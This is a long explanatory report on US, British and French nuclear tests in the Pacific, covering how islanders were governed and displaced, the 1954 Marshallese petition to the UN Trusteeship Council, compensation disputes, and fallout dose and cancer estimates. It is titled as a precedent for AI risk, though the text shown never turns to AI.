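# Pacific nuclear testing and the claims of exposed peoples as a precedent for AI risk

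## What was tested in the Pacific, and who governed the islands?

Between 1946 and 1996 the United States, Britain and France exploded 293 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands, in the central Pacific islands that now belong to Kiribati, and in French Polynesia. None of these places was an independent state at the time, and their inhabitants had no vote on the tests. Many were exposed to fallout, the radioactive material that descends after an explosion, and some lost their home islands. Islanders, neighbouring states and servicemen who worked at the sites have pressed claims against the testing powers ever since. On 1 October 2026 the Marshall Islands asked the UN Human Rights Council for help in obtaining a remedy, according to Reuters' *UN urges more US action on Marshall Islands nuclear legacy*.

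| Testing state | Sites | Years | Tests | Total yield | Status of the territory then | Status now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Bikini and Enewetak atolls, Marshall Islands | 1946–1958 | 67 | 108.5 Mt | US military occupation; from 1947 a UN trust territory under US administration | Independent republic, in free association with the United States since 1986 |
| Britain | Malden Island and Kiritimati (Christmas Island) | 1957–1958 | 9 | 7.9 Mt | British colony (Gilbert and Ellice Islands) | Part of Kiribati, independent since 1979 |
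| United States | Kiritimati | 1962 | 24 | 23.3 Mt | British colony | Part of Kiribati |
| France | Moruroa and Fangataufa atolls, French Polynesia | 1966–1996 | 193 (46 atmospheric, 147 underground) | Roughly 10 Mt for the atmospheric tests | French overseas territory | French overseas collectivity with its own government; on the UN's decolonisation list since 2013 |

Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton (kt) is a thousand tons and a megaton (Mt) is a million. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of 15 kt. An atmospheric test takes place in the open air, at the surface or over water, rather than underground.

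The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), the official American list, records 23 tests at Bikini and 43 at Enewetak. A balloon test at 86,000 feet over the sea near the two atolls brings the total to 67. *Addressing the challenges and barriers* (2024), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) on the nuclear legacy of the Marshall Islands, compares the combined yield to one Hiroshima bomb a day for nearly twenty years. Six very large explosions between 1952 and 1958 released more than 60 per cent of the energy. The largest, Castle Bravo, reached 15 Mt at Bikini on 1 March 1954. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, by the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), puts the yield of all the world's atmospheric tests at 440 Mt, so the Marshall Islands tests made up about a quarter of the total.

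Britain had tested smaller atomic weapons in Australia since 1952. In 1956, as public concern about fallout grew, the Australian government refused to allow hydrogen bomb tests for "safety reasons", according to *British nuclear tests in the central Pacific* by Ruff (2022), a physician who campaigns against nuclear weapons. Britain therefore turned to its own colony in the central Pacific, in some haste because an international suspension of testing was in prospect. It fired three devices at Malden in 1957 and six more at Kiritimati by September 1958. The nine tests had a total yield of 7,869 kt, according to *United Kingdom's Nuclear Tests*, a table on the Atomic Archive website.

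The American test series of 1962, which Britain allowed on Kiritimati, was about three times as powerful as the whole British series, though accounts of the island often leave it out. Between 25 April and 11 July, US aircraft dropped 24 devices near the island. Roughly three-quarters of the explosive yield in what is now Kiribati was therefore American, although Britain governed the people living there.

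France had tested nuclear weapons in the Algerian Sahara since 1960. According to *Proposition de loi visant à reconnaître les victimes de l'exposition aux essais nucléaires français* (Le Gac and Reid Arbelot, 2026), a report to the French National Assembly, France then wanted a hydrogen bomb but did not yet know how to test one underground, so it looked for a more remote place to test in the open air. The French Defence Council chose Polynesia on 27 July 1962, three weeks after Algeria became independent. Low population density was among the reasons. The two deputies give 86 inhabitants per square kilometre for mainland France at the time, 4.7 for Algeria and 0.02 for French Polynesia. The Polynesian figure only makes sense if it includes the ocean, since on land area alone it would mean about eighty people in the entire territory. Tureia, the nearest inhabited island to Moruroa, kept its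 population throughout the thirty years of testing and received a fallout shelter. French Polynesia ceded Moruroa and Fangataufa to the French state free of charge, on the understanding that they would be returned when the tests ended.

In all three island groups, no government answerable to the inhabitants could refuse the tests, whereas Australia could refuse and did. Independence did not always end testing, though. The Évian accords of 1962, which ended the Algerian war, let France continue testing underground in the Sahara for five years, under annexes that the parties did not publish at the time.

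### Trust territory and colony

Formally, the Marshallese had more protection than the other two peoples. Japan had occupied their islands in the First World War and then held them under a League of Nations mandate, and the United States captured them in the Second World War. In March 1946 the US Navy moved the 167 inhabitants of Bikini off their atoll, and in July it exploded two bombs there. The United States was then an occupying power "with no internationally legitimized jurisdiction", according to *Visit to the Marshall Islands* (Gaviria Betancur, 2025), a report by the UN Special Rapporteur on internally displaced persons.

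That changed on 2 April 1947, when the UN Security Council approved a trusteeship. A state administers a trust territory under UN supervision, with duties towards its inhabitants but without sovereignty over it. The United States undertook to promote the islanders' social advancement and to protect their rights, fundamental freedoms and health. It carried out the other 65 tests while bound by that undertaking. Inhabitants of a trust territory could also petition the Trusteeship Council, the UN organ that supervised such territories. A weakness of the arrangement was that the Pacific islands were a strategic trust, the only one, and the UN Charter gives the UN's powers over strategic areas to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

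The Marshallese adopted their own constitution in 1979, but the United States did not recognise their independence until 21 October 1986, when the Compact of Free Association came into force. Under this treaty, the islands govern themselves and the United States is responsible for their defence. The Compact came with the Section 177 Agreement, which created a fund of 150 million dollars for the victims of the tests. The agreement also closed off every other claim, so the Marshall Islands gave up its most important claims just as it became a state able to bring them.

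The Gilbert and Ellice Islands were a colony, under the sovereignty of a distant state whose government answered to voters elsewhere. The UN Charter obliged the ruling power to promote the well-being of a colony's people and to send the UN statistics on their condition, but it gave those people no council of their own to petition. French Polynesia was somewhere between a colony and a province. Its people were French citizens and elected a deputy to the National Assembly in Paris, but one deputy could do little about a decision of the Defence Council.

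### Fallout and the millisievert

A nuclear explosion splits atoms into fragments, many of them radioactive. Where these land depends largely on the height of the burst. Close to the surface, the fireball sucks up coral, soil and water, and the fragments stick to this material, much of which soon falls back down. For a surface test, UNSCEAR assumes that half of the heat-resistant fragments land in the immediate vicinity and another quarter within a few thousand kilometres downwind. It assumes that about half of the more volatile fragments, such as caesium-137 and iodine-131, land in those two zones combined. The rest spread around the world, as do nearly all the fragments from a high enough explosion.

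UNSCEAR also gives a rule for "high enough". A test counts as an airburst if its height in metres is at least

55 × Y^0.4

where Y is the yield in kilotons. For Castle Bravo, with Y at 15,000, this gives a height of about 2,600 metres. The United States set Bravo off about two metres above the ground. Bighorn, the largest of the 1962 explosions at Kiritimati (7.65 Mt), needed about 2,000 metres and went off at 3,600. By the same formula all 24 American tests at Kiritimati were airbursts, and this is one reason why the evidence of heavy local fallout is so much stronger for the Marshall Islands. The formula takes no account of the weather, however. Rain that falls through a radioactive cloud can bring the material down early, and British veterans and their government have argued for decades over whether it rained on Kiritimati after the blasts.

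People near a test can receive radiation from outside the body, which stops when they leave the area or the source decays. They can also breathe in or swallow radioactive particles, which keep irradiating them from inside. Caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity and plutonium-239 takes 24,000, so an atoll can remain hazardous long after the last test.

The millisievert (mSv) is a unit of radiation dose weighted for its biological effect. The usual limit for the public from artificial sources is 1 mSv a year. The CDC, the US public health agency, estimated that Americans received an average of about 0.7 mSv from the large Pacific and Soviet tests over nearly half a century, equal to two to three years of external radiation from nature. People under Bravo's cloud received far more. Very high doses cause nausea and burns within a short time. Lower doses raise the probability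 of cancer, usually many years later, and this delay causes most of the difficulties of proof.

### Who could claim, and before which court

Three kinds of claimant have come forward, and the law treats them differently.

The Marshallese, the Gilbertese and the Polynesians lived under the rule of a testing power. A people injured by a foreign state normally relies on its own government to take up the case. For these peoples, that government was the one responsible for the tests or, at Kiritimati in 1962, the one that had lent the island to an ally. They could petition and protest, or they could go to the testing state's courts, where they faced sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent. A legislature can consent by statute to some kinds of claim, on its own conditions, and can later withdraw that consent. OHCHR reports that American courts dismissed the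 Marshallese suits over lost property for lack of jurisdiction, on the basis of the Section 177 Agreement. Immunity also applies in foreign courts, so a court in the Marshall Islands cannot ordinarily try the United States for its official acts.

Independent states downwind are in a different position because they can deal with the testing power as legal equals. These bystander states bear a risk from a programme in which they take no part. Australia and New Zealand were bystanders to the French tests, as was Fiji after its independence in 1970. Australia and New Zealand had earlier supported British testing, Australia by hosting twelve tests and New Zealand by sending sailors to the series at Kiritimati.

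A state with a grievance of this kind may consider the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, but here too the other state must consent. A domestic court can require a defendant to appear because the legislature that set it up also governs him. States have no such authority above them. The governments that wrote the ICJ's founding treaty kept the right to choose whether to be judged, and joining the UN does not amount to consent. A state can agree to put one particular dispute before the Court, or it may have signed another treaty that sends disputes there. It can also accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance under the "optional clause", often with reservations. A government that expects a legal challenge over its weapons can therefore exclude defence matters through a reservation, or withdraw its acceptance for future cases. UN bodies can ask the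 Court for an advisory opinion, a statement of the law that needs no state's consent and binds nobody.

Servicemen make up the remaining group. Nearly 14,000 British military and scientific staff went to the central Pacific for the hydrogen bomb tests, along with hundreds of New Zealand sailors, Fijian troops and Gilbertese labourers. The historians Hill and Hogg write in *What a secret report reveals about British nuclear weapons tests* (2026) that only about 250 villagers lived on Kiritimati at the time. The men's claims rest on their service. British veterans can apply for a war pension, which requires them only to raise a reasonable doubt about the cause of an illness, a much lighter burden than in a civil court. It was not obvious which state owed the Fijians and New Zealanders anything, because Britain ran the tests, but the Fijians came from what was then another British colony and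 the New Zealanders served their own government.

### What the claimants have asked for

While testing continued, the most urgent demand was for it to stop. That demand faded in the Pacific after France exploded its last device on 27 January 1996. Claimants have continued to demand compensation for illness and death and, in the Marshall Islands, for the loss of land. Governments have often preferred to pay ex gratia, without admitting legal liability, and claimants have tended to see such payments as a way of avoiding the question of responsibility.

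Medical care and clean-up are a third aim and the hardest to complete, because cancers appear decades after exposure and contaminated soil has to be stored somewhere. On Runit Island, in Enewetak Atoll, the United States put radioactive debris into a bomb crater and capped it with concrete. It did not line the bottom, so groundwater that rises and falls with the tide reaches the waste.

Claimants have also sought the test records, the measurements taken at the time, and an official admission of what happened. The UN report that came before the Human Rights Council in October 2026 called on the United States to provide health care and release everything still secret about the tests. According to Reuters, Washington has said in the past that it has settled all claims in full. Access to the records also affects compensation, because most schemes require claimants to show some exposure, and the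 readings that could show it are mostly in the archives of the state that did the testing.

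## Were the exposed peoples asked, and what did their protests achieve while testing went on?

The United States, Britain and France gave the islanders no chance to refuse. The United States and France asked for land only after choosing it for their tests, and Britain used Kiritimati without asking the people who lived there. Petitions during the testing years brought better precautions and promises of payment but did not stop the tests.

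### Consent in the three territories

In February 1946, after the US government had already picked Bikini Atoll as a test site, Commodore Ben Wyatt, the American military governor of the Marshall Islands, went there and spoke to the people after church. He asked whether they would leave for a time so that the United States could test a new weapon "for the good of mankind and to end all world wars". Their chief, Juda, replied that they would go, trusting in God. The US Navy had captured the islands only two years before, so the Bikinians could hardly have refused. They also could not have known what they were agreeing to, because nobody could tell them when the atoll would be fit to live on again.

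Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, and his fellow lawyers Reichardt and Stanley later reviewed the history for the Marshall Islands government. In *The Nuclear Claims Tribunal of the Republic of the Marshall Islands* (2003), they wrote that the Navy "obliged" the residents to move. The exchange of 1946 did have one legal consequence, though. When the Bikinians sued in the 1980s, an American court at first refused to dismiss the case, holding that they could claim breach of an implied contract of 1946, under which the United States had taken on a trustee's duties towards them.

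The absence was not temporary. The Navy took the Bikinians to Rongerik, 140 miles away, and they later moved to Kili, a single island without a lagoon. In 1968 President Johnson announced that Bikini was safe, and some families returned the next year. By 1978 scientists had found alarming levels of radiation in their bodies from food grown on the atoll, and the islanders had to leave again. The Navy moved the people of Enewetak to Ujelang in December 1947. They spent 33 years there and suffered from malnutrition.

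Kiritimati had no customary landowners to negotiate with. Its villagers had come from the Gilbert Islands to work on coconut plantations. In planning papers of November 1956, British officials estimated how much fallout would give a certain dose to people who wore boots and clothing and washed, and how much would give the same dose to "primitive peoples", who they assumed did neither. Fallout that stays on bare skin gives a larger dose, so keeping the dose the same for both groups required a lower contamination limit for islanders. The distinction therefore did not in itself allow islanders to receive more radiation. But the officials also concluded that the hazard would be very slight and would affect only "primitive peoples", and they treated this as acceptable without anyone asking the people concerned.

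In February 1964 the permanent commission of French Polynesia's elected territorial assembly, a small committee that acted for the assembly between sessions, voted to cede Moruroa and Fangataufa to the French state. The Defence Council in Paris had chosen Polynesia for the tests more than eighteen months earlier. The committee had no say over whether France would test there, and neither it nor the public had the information to judge the danger. In the explanatory text of a compensation bill, *Proposition de loi visant à reconnaître les victimes*, Reid Arbelot and Le Gac (2025) write that defence secrecy and Polynesia's distance from Paris helped to play down or conceal the consequences, and that governments of every political persuasion scheduled tests despite local protests. In 1995 President Chirac resumed testing against vehement opposition in the territory, this time to perfect the technology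 for simulating explosions.

### The Marshallese petition of 1954

The trusteeship gave the Marshallese a formal way to protest that the other two peoples lacked, and they used it within eight weeks of Castle Bravo. The *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954) is dated 20 April, and the US Mission to the United Nations forwarded it to Washington. Eleven members of a Marshallese Congress committee signed it, including a judge, a medical practitioner and several teachers, as did a hundred other citizens. They explained that they could have collected more signatures, but a ship needed about three months to go round all the atolls.

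They described people from Rongelap and Utirik who were suffering from burns, nausea and hair loss, and whose recovery "no one can promise with any certainty". They wrote at equal length about land. Japan had taken parts of six atolls for its fortifications, the US military was keeping Kwajalein Island, and the tests had now emptied four atolls. "Where next?" was the question on everyone's mind. They asked first for all experiments with "lethal weapons" in the area to cease immediately. If the tests were "absolutely necessary" for the well-being of everyone in the world and could not take place elsewhere, they asked for four other things:

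- evacuation of people and valuables before any explosion, with all other possible precautions
- safety instruction for everyone in the area (the people of Rongelap had not known that they should stop drinking their water once the dust had settled)
- money set aside in advance for land, houses and possessions
- training for Marshallese medical workers

The petitioners also took care to say that they were not repudiating American rule, which they called the most agreeable in their memory.

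The fallback request was prudent, but it also made it easier for Washington to refuse. The State Department's *Marshallese Petition* (1954), a reply drafted in May, expressed regret, praised the petitioners' restraint and said that Washington could not promise to stop testing. It added that, "as the petitioners rightly imply", Washington would not be testing unless careful study had shown the tests to be necessary for general peace and security. The department thus treated a condition the Marshallese had set as a point they had conceded. It agreed to almost all of their other requests.

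The full answer to the petition came at the Trusteeship Council in July, in statements by Sears, Midkiff and Heine (1954). Mason Sears, the US representative, called the petition "reasonable and helpful". He said that the experiments could not have been carried out with less danger anywhere else under American jurisdiction. He defended the right to test by saying that the UN had approved the islands in 1947 as a strategic area where atomic tests had already taken place. He was therefore using the explosions of 1946, which preceded the trusteeship, as evidence that the trusteeship permitted more of them. Sears also said that everyone exposed had recovered. Frank Midkiff, the High Commissioner of the territory, guaranteed fair compensation for losses of all kinds and said that the displaced people would keep title to their land. He admitted that the Bikinians had not found Kili "entirely suitable"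 and were crossing to another atoll to fish and raise pigs.

Dwight Heine, a school superintendent who had helped draft the petition, spoke for the Marshallese as an adviser on the American delegation and a guest of the State Department. He remarked that people in New York had just been arrested for setting off firecrackers on the Fourth of July, and that the hydrogen bomb was a "super-fire-cracker" that needed super-safety rules. He might not have reached New York without the invitation, but it meant that the petitioners' only spokesman in the room was part of the delegation of the government they were complaining about.

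Three draft resolutions went to a vote. Gerig recorded the results for a State Department colleague in *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*.

| Draft by | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Seek an ICJ opinion on whether the tests were legal, with no more tests until then | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | Call on the United States to stop testing in the territory | 1 | 9 | 2 |
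| Belgium, Britain and France | Recommend precautions if the United States considered more tests necessary for world peace and security | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The Council adopted the third draft on 15 July as resolution 1082 (XIV). A British minister told the House of Commons that it recommended that the United States ensure "that no inhabitants of the territory were again endangered" (Hansard, 1954). The resolution did not explicitly approve the tests, but State Department officials took it to imply that the tests had to continue.

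India's proposal was the one that could have made a legal difference. Even a non-binding finding that a trustee may not explode hydrogen bombs in its trust territory would have been awkward for the United States, which rested its case on the trusteeship agreement. The United Nations record of the debate shows that one delegate accepted that the question was human and moral as well as legal, but thought the legal aspect offered the best hope of a practical solution. Leslie Munro of New Zealand countered that no one in the Council had objected to earlier tests. *Marshall Island H-Bomb Tests* (The Press, 1954) reports that he described the islands used for the explosions as little more than sand spits that had never been inhabited. That may have been true of those islets, but people had lived on the two atolls they belonged to until the Navy removed them.

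The composition of the Council made India's defeat likely. The UN Charter gave half the seats to states that administered trust territories, and six of the seven votes against India came from such states. They had little interest in having a court examine how a trustee used its territory. Britain and France, which co-sponsored the successful draft, later tested in the Pacific themselves. India said it would take the matter to the General Assembly, but the ICJ never gave an opinion on the matter. In October 2026 the UN human rights office suggested that the international community consider an apology through the Trusteeship Council, according to the Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026).

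Even so, the petition had some effect in Washington. In August 1954 the deputy US representative passed on two warnings from Sears in a letter (US Mission to the United Nations, 1954). Sears warned that a second accident might cost the United States the support of even its closest allies, and that the delay in paying the Bikinians was already drawing criticism in the Council. The officials who had to defend the tests in public every year were now arguing within the government for caution and payment.

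The Marshallese found it easier to obtain precautions than an end to testing. In March 1956, shortly before a new test series, their committee sent its petition again. McCool (1956) circulated it within the US Atomic Energy Commission, together with the draft American reply, in *Petitions of the Marshallese and Related Actions*. The petitioners noted that Washington had not heeded their first request. They were fairly satisfied with the medical care and housing of the Rongelap people, who were still in exile, but the owners of Bikini and Enewetak had received neither compensation nor a date of return.

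The United States replied, in the petitioners' own words, that further tests were "absolutely necessary for the eventual well-being of all the people of this world". It said President Eisenhower had made the decision himself because of the Soviet threat. This time the warning area included no inhabited islands. The United States promised more weather stations, aircraft to track the clouds, radiation monitors on 16 islands and a ready evacuation plan. It also conceded that the Marshallese had "cause for dissatisfaction" over land, because officials had dealt with other districts' claims first. The Council again endorsed precautions over the opposition of India and the Soviet Union, and called for the land claims to be settled urgently.

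No later test in the Marshall Islands exposed inhabited atolls to fallout on the scale of Bravo. The petition was probably only part of the reason, since Bravo had also injured American servicemen and Japanese fishermen, and the military had its own reasons to avoid another accident like it. The petition's main request was that the tests stop, but the official American list shows that 50 of the 67 tests took place after the Council's 1954 resolution.

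### Why Japan received money first

Bravo's fallout also fell on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23. The men developed radiation sickness, and one died that September. Contaminated catches alarmed the Japanese public and lowered fish prices. On 4 January 1955, ten months after the explosion, the United States gave Japan $2 million "without reference to the question of legal liability".

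The US embassy had first proposed far less, 150,000 dollars, according to an internal State Department paper. Japan answered with an estimate of slightly over 7 million, of which only about 800,000 was direct damage. The rest was lost profit, lower prices and government spending. The US ambassador in Tokyo, John Allison, considered the problem more political than legal, and wanted a quick settlement before the Japanese prime minister visited Washington. In an April telegram, Allison (1954) noted that a single lump sum would also avoid a precedent for indirect damage that might expose the United States to continuing liability "in Japan and elsewhere". Japanese officials privately thought that the United States was legally liable, and in December they tried to remove the words "act of grace" from the draft. The embassy told them that the point was essential, and Japan accepted the money without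 pressing the argument.

The Marshallese had suffered much graver losses than the Japanese and had an explicit promise of compensation, but they had no government of their own to refuse a low offer. Their claims went to the administration that had caused the damage, which could leave them waiting behind claims from other districts. Japan had regained its sovereignty in 1952, and Washington badly wanted to keep it as an ally. Japanese officials could name a sum and refuse to settle the dispute unless the Americans paid it.

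Both the Japanese and the Marshallese received money, but neither obtained an admission of liability. The Japanese cabinet gave at least three-quarters of Japan's payment to the tuna industry. The boat's owner and crew shared 151,000 dollars, only about 5,500 for each fisherman. The United States made a first payment for Bikini late in 1956, and in 1964 Congress voted 950,000 dollars for the people of Rongelap, or roughly 11,000 for each of the 82 recipients. This was more per person than the fishermen had received, but it came ten years after Bravo, and Congress alone decided the amount. Sovereignty therefore most clearly affected how quickly payment came and who could bargain over it.

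### The treaty of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty stopped three of the nuclear powers from carrying out the open-air tests that most alarmed the public. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it came into force that October. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained lawful as long as no radioactive debris left the testing state's territory. The treaty did not require the parties to do anything for people whom earlier tests had exposed.

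Protest against fallout had been growing for nine years by then. Bravo "created outrage around the world" and pressure for a ban, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). In a commemorative speech quoted in Ploughshares' *Sixty Years Under the Shadow of Castle Bravo*, Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior American arms control official, linked the treaty to the victims in Japan and the Marshall Islands, people downwind of the Nevada test site, and mothers who found radioactive material in their children's milk. She also pointed to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Such a speech is weak evidence of what moved the negotiators, and the influence of public opinion is hard to separate from that of the crisis.

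The terms of the treaty partly support the idea that fallout mattered. The three governments gave up the tests that spread it but kept testing underground, and the United States exploded more devices after 1963 than before. But the difficulty of verifying a ban on underground tests would have led to much the same terms. Each side could detect an atmospheric explosion from outside the other's territory, but a small underground one could pass for an earthquake, and the negotiators had failed to agree on inspections. Fear of fallout probably led the governments to seek an agreement, and the dispute over inspections limited it to a partial ban.

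The treaty came late for the Pacific, after Eisenhower's moratorium had ended testing in the Marshall Islands and the American series at Kiritimati was over. It barred the signatories from resuming those tests unless they withdrew. Polynesians were the people most at risk from then on, and the treaty did not protect them because France refused to sign. President de Gaulle objected that the three signatories would keep their arsenals and go on improving them through underground tests. France could not yet test a hydrogen bomb underground, so the same terms would have restricted it much more. It exploded its first device at Moruroa on 2 July 1966 and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974, by which time Australia and New Zealand had taken it to court.

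## How much harm did the fallout do, and why is it hard to prove for one person?

The Castle Bravo test exposed the people of Rongelap so heavily that fallout probably accounts for more than half of their cancers. Most other islanders received far lower doses, which may account for one or two cancers in every hundred. Researchers can estimate how many extra cancers the fallout will cause in a population, but they cannot tell which patients would not have developed cancer without the tests.

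### Castle Bravo and the Marshall Islands

On 1 March 1954 unexpected winds carried Bravo's fallout east over inhabited atolls, exposing 64 people on Rongelap Island, 18 more from the same community on nearby Ailinginae, and 157 on Utrik. The United States evacuated Rongelap and Ailinginae about 51 hours after the explosion and Utrik after about 67 hours. Before they left, the islanders swallowed fallout that had settled on their food, plates and hands.

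The fullest estimate of the radiation doses Marshall Islanders received is *Radiation Doses and Cancer Risks in the Marshall Islands* (2010), by Simon, Bouville and colleagues, most of them at the US National Cancer Institute. They started with measurements of iodine-131 in urine that American scientists had collected from exposed adults about two weeks after Bravo. From these they estimated how much iodine people had swallowed, then used the known composition of fallout to estimate the amounts of other radioactive substances. For the remaining atolls, they used soil samples and old radiation readings to estimate how much fallout each test had left, and assumed that people everywhere swallowed the same proportion of it. They concluded that 20 tests had left measurable fallout on inhabited atolls.

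The dose estimates are in milligrays (mGy), a unit of the energy that radiation deposits in tissue. For the gamma rays from fallout, 1 mGy to the whole body equals 1 millisievert (mSv). A dose to only the thyroid, a gland in the neck, counts for much less in millisieverts because that unit takes the whole body into account. The thyroid was the organ most at risk because it concentrates iodine, including radioactive iodine.

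| Population | External dose, adults (mGy) | Thyroid dose, adults (mGy) | Thyroid dose, children born in 1952 (mGy) | Share of all cancers due to fallout (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap | 1,600 | 9,200 | 23,000 | 55% (28–69) |
| Utrik | 130 | 890 | 2,000 | 10% (2.4–22) |
| Kwajalein | 22 | 89 | 157 | 2.2% (0.5–4.8) |
| Majuro | 9.8 | 33 | 68 | 0.76% (0.16–1.8) |

The cancer shares for Kwajalein and Majuro cover the middle and southern atolls around them. Nearly three-quarters of the population lived in the south. Bravo caused more than 90 per cent of the thyroid dose on Rongelap and Utrik but only 5 per cent on Kwajalein, where most of the dose came from other tests.

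Simon and colleagues projected that fallout would cause about 170 extra cancers among 24,783 Marshallese born by 1970, in addition to the roughly 10,600 expected without it. About 50 of the extra cancers were in the thyroid. They expected 65 of the 170 to appear after 2008, half a century after the last test.

The figure of 170 is a projection, because the Marshall Islands had no cancer records reliable enough to count the cases. Researchers had looked directly only at thyroid disease. *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing* (Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues, 2007), for example, reports 30 thyroid cancers diagnosed among 3,709 people born before Bravo and screened between 1993 and 1997. The National Cancer Institute's earlier projection, given to a US Senate committee in 2004, was about 530 extra cancers. The institute had deliberately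 erred on the high side, and better estimates of thyroid and colon doses later cut the figure by two-thirds, even though the newer study covered about twice as many people. The 90 per cent range around the newer figure is still wide, from roughly 45 to 370. Scientists working for the US government, which had carried out the tests, led both studies, although they published the later one, with its methods, in a peer-reviewed journal.

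### The cloud over Tahiti

On 17 July 1974 France exploded a 4 kt device called Centaure under a balloon, 270 metres above Moruroa. UNSCEAR's formula counts an explosion of that size as an airburst above about 96 metres, so little debris should have come down nearby. But the cloud rose to 5,200 metres instead of the predicted 8,500, and the wind turned west. Two days later the cloud reached Tahiti, the territory's most populated island, where rain brought debris down. *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* (Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed, 2021) found that the authorities could compute the path of contaminated air several days ahead but did not warn the population.

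In 2006 the military branch of the French atomic energy commission (CEA) published estimates of the doses from the most significant tests. They imply that about 11,000 people received more than 1 mSv in a year, the threshold France now uses for compensation. Philippe and colleagues put the number at about 110,000, or 90 per cent of the population.

Most of the difference comes from the area around Papeete, the capital, where about 80,000 people lived. The CEA had used the fallout that a nearby station measured on a single day, but the total over the whole episode was 36 per cent higher. It had also assumed that Papeete received 13 per cent as much fallout as the station. The original 1974 map gave a range of 10 to 30 per cent, but copies in later government publications gave 10 to 20 per cent. The corrections raise the estimated dose in Papeete from 0.45 to 0.94 mSv for an adult, and from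 1.19 to 2.03 mSv for a child aged one or two.

The figure of 110,000 is better read as an upper estimate. It relies on the top of the map's range, and even then adults in Papeete exceed 1 mSv only at the upper end of the statistical margin (1.10 mSv). Children from the age of one exceed it on the central estimate. But the CEA had published no new reconstructions for 35 of the atmospheric tests, some of which could have added to a person's dose in the same year.

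In the Gambier Islands, much closer to Moruroa, the estimated dose depends on what people drank. For Aldebaran, the first test in 1966, the CEA's worst case assumed that people drank from the main village's stream. Outlying households drank rainwater collected from their roofs, and it was about twenty times as contaminated. This and other corrections raise the estimated maximum dose for a small child from about 9 to 25 mSv.

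A dose above a legal threshold does not show that anyone fell ill. *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* (de Vathaire, Zidane and colleagues, 2023) compared 395 thyroid cancer patients with 555 similar people without the disease. Its lead author works at Inserm, the French state's medical research institute. Among those alive during the tests, the average thyroid dose was 4.7 mGy for the patients and 4.6 mGy for the others, and the study found no clear link between dose and cancer. Using a standard risk model, it estimated that fallout would cause 29 extra thyroid cancers (range 8 to 97) over the lifetimes of everyone present, compared with 1,524 that would occur anyway.

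The lack of a clear link is only weak evidence that the fallout was harmless. With so few extra cases to find, a study of this size could easily have missed them, as de Vathaire and colleagues acknowledge. They did get a significant result in one version of their analysis, which left out very small tumours that doctors may find only because they are looking for them. The Polynesian cancer registry also did not take part in the second half of the study.

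Both teams used the internal reports of France's radiation services, which the government declassified in 2013. Their findings are compatible, because nearly everyone in the territory may have received more than 1 mSv while only a few dozen developed thyroid cancer as a result.

### Readings from Kiritimati

The evidence for Kiritimati is mostly instrument readings and testimony. Even the number of islanders present is uncertain. Hill and Hogg give 250, but a report from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, gives 500.

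The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), part of the Ministry of Defence, compiled the monitoring data in 1993 in the Clare report. Ministers relied on it to maintain that no fallout had landed on populated areas. In 2014 AWE scientists re-examined the data and concluded that the report was "incomplete and, in some cases, factually inaccurate". Their review became public in March 2026. According to Hill and Hogg, it records contaminated fish and radiation of up to seven times the natural background after the explosions. LABRATS, a campaign group for test veterans, reports that a naval laboratory took some of the raised readings while checking fish after the test of 8 November 1957. Many of the troops regularly ate seafood, according to The Past's *New evidence comes to light for Britain's nuclear test veterans*.

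A reading of seven times background is good evidence that fallout reached the island, but it does not by itself indicate a high dose. A week at that level would have given someone outdoors about six extra weeks' worth of natural radiation. But such readings do not measure what people swallowed, and they may have missed the worst places. Ruff writes that the largest British test, Grapple Y in April 1958, went off lower than planned and sucked up water and debris, and that the wind then blew the main cloud over the island. Men who were there described being soaked by rain and later losing hair and suffering skin burns. If radiation caused those symptoms, some people received far higher doses than the readings indicate.

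### Who held the measurements

In all three places, the government that ran the tests took most of the measurements and decided who could see them. American government scientists collected the 1954 urine samples, and Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, kept measuring radioactivity in the bodies of the Rongelap and Utrik people into the 1980s.

French officials evacuated a visiting minister from the Gambier Islands before the cloud from the Aldebaran test arrived, but did not warn the inhabitants. The declassified documents show that a survey team then suggested it might be necessary to understate the doses to keep the islanders' trust. The defence ministry's 477-page report of 2006 did not cite the original records. France asked the International Atomic Energy Agency to arrange a review, but the experts assumed that all the data and calculations were correct. According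 to Philippe and colleagues, the French compensation committee nevertheless described the results as "validated".

In Britain, AWE told the European Court of Human Rights in 1997 that there had been no fallout on Christmas Island, according to LABRATS. A pensions tribunal relied extensively on the Clare report in 2012 and 2013. The review that contradicted the report stayed secret for more than a decade. Forces News' *Nuclear test veterans* reports that a minister has told Parliament that parts of the Ministry of Defence and government lawyers knew of the review in 2014. Hill and Hogg say that whistleblowers leaked it, but the World Socialist Web Site (2026) reports that the law firm McCue Jury obtained it through a freedom of information request.

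The ministry's lawyers had also compiled a database of more than 28,000 files to deal with veterans' compensation claims, and the public could access it only from 2025. In 2018 Tobias Ellwood, then a defence minister, told Parliament that the ministry could find no information about blood tests on servicemen. He has since said he "inadvertently misled" Parliament, according to WSB Radio's *UK nuclear test veterans win 40-year battle for inquiry*. In 2026 the prime minister authorised an inquiry.

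Where the records are missing or wrong, claimants who have to prove their dose usually bear the consequences.

### The probability of causation

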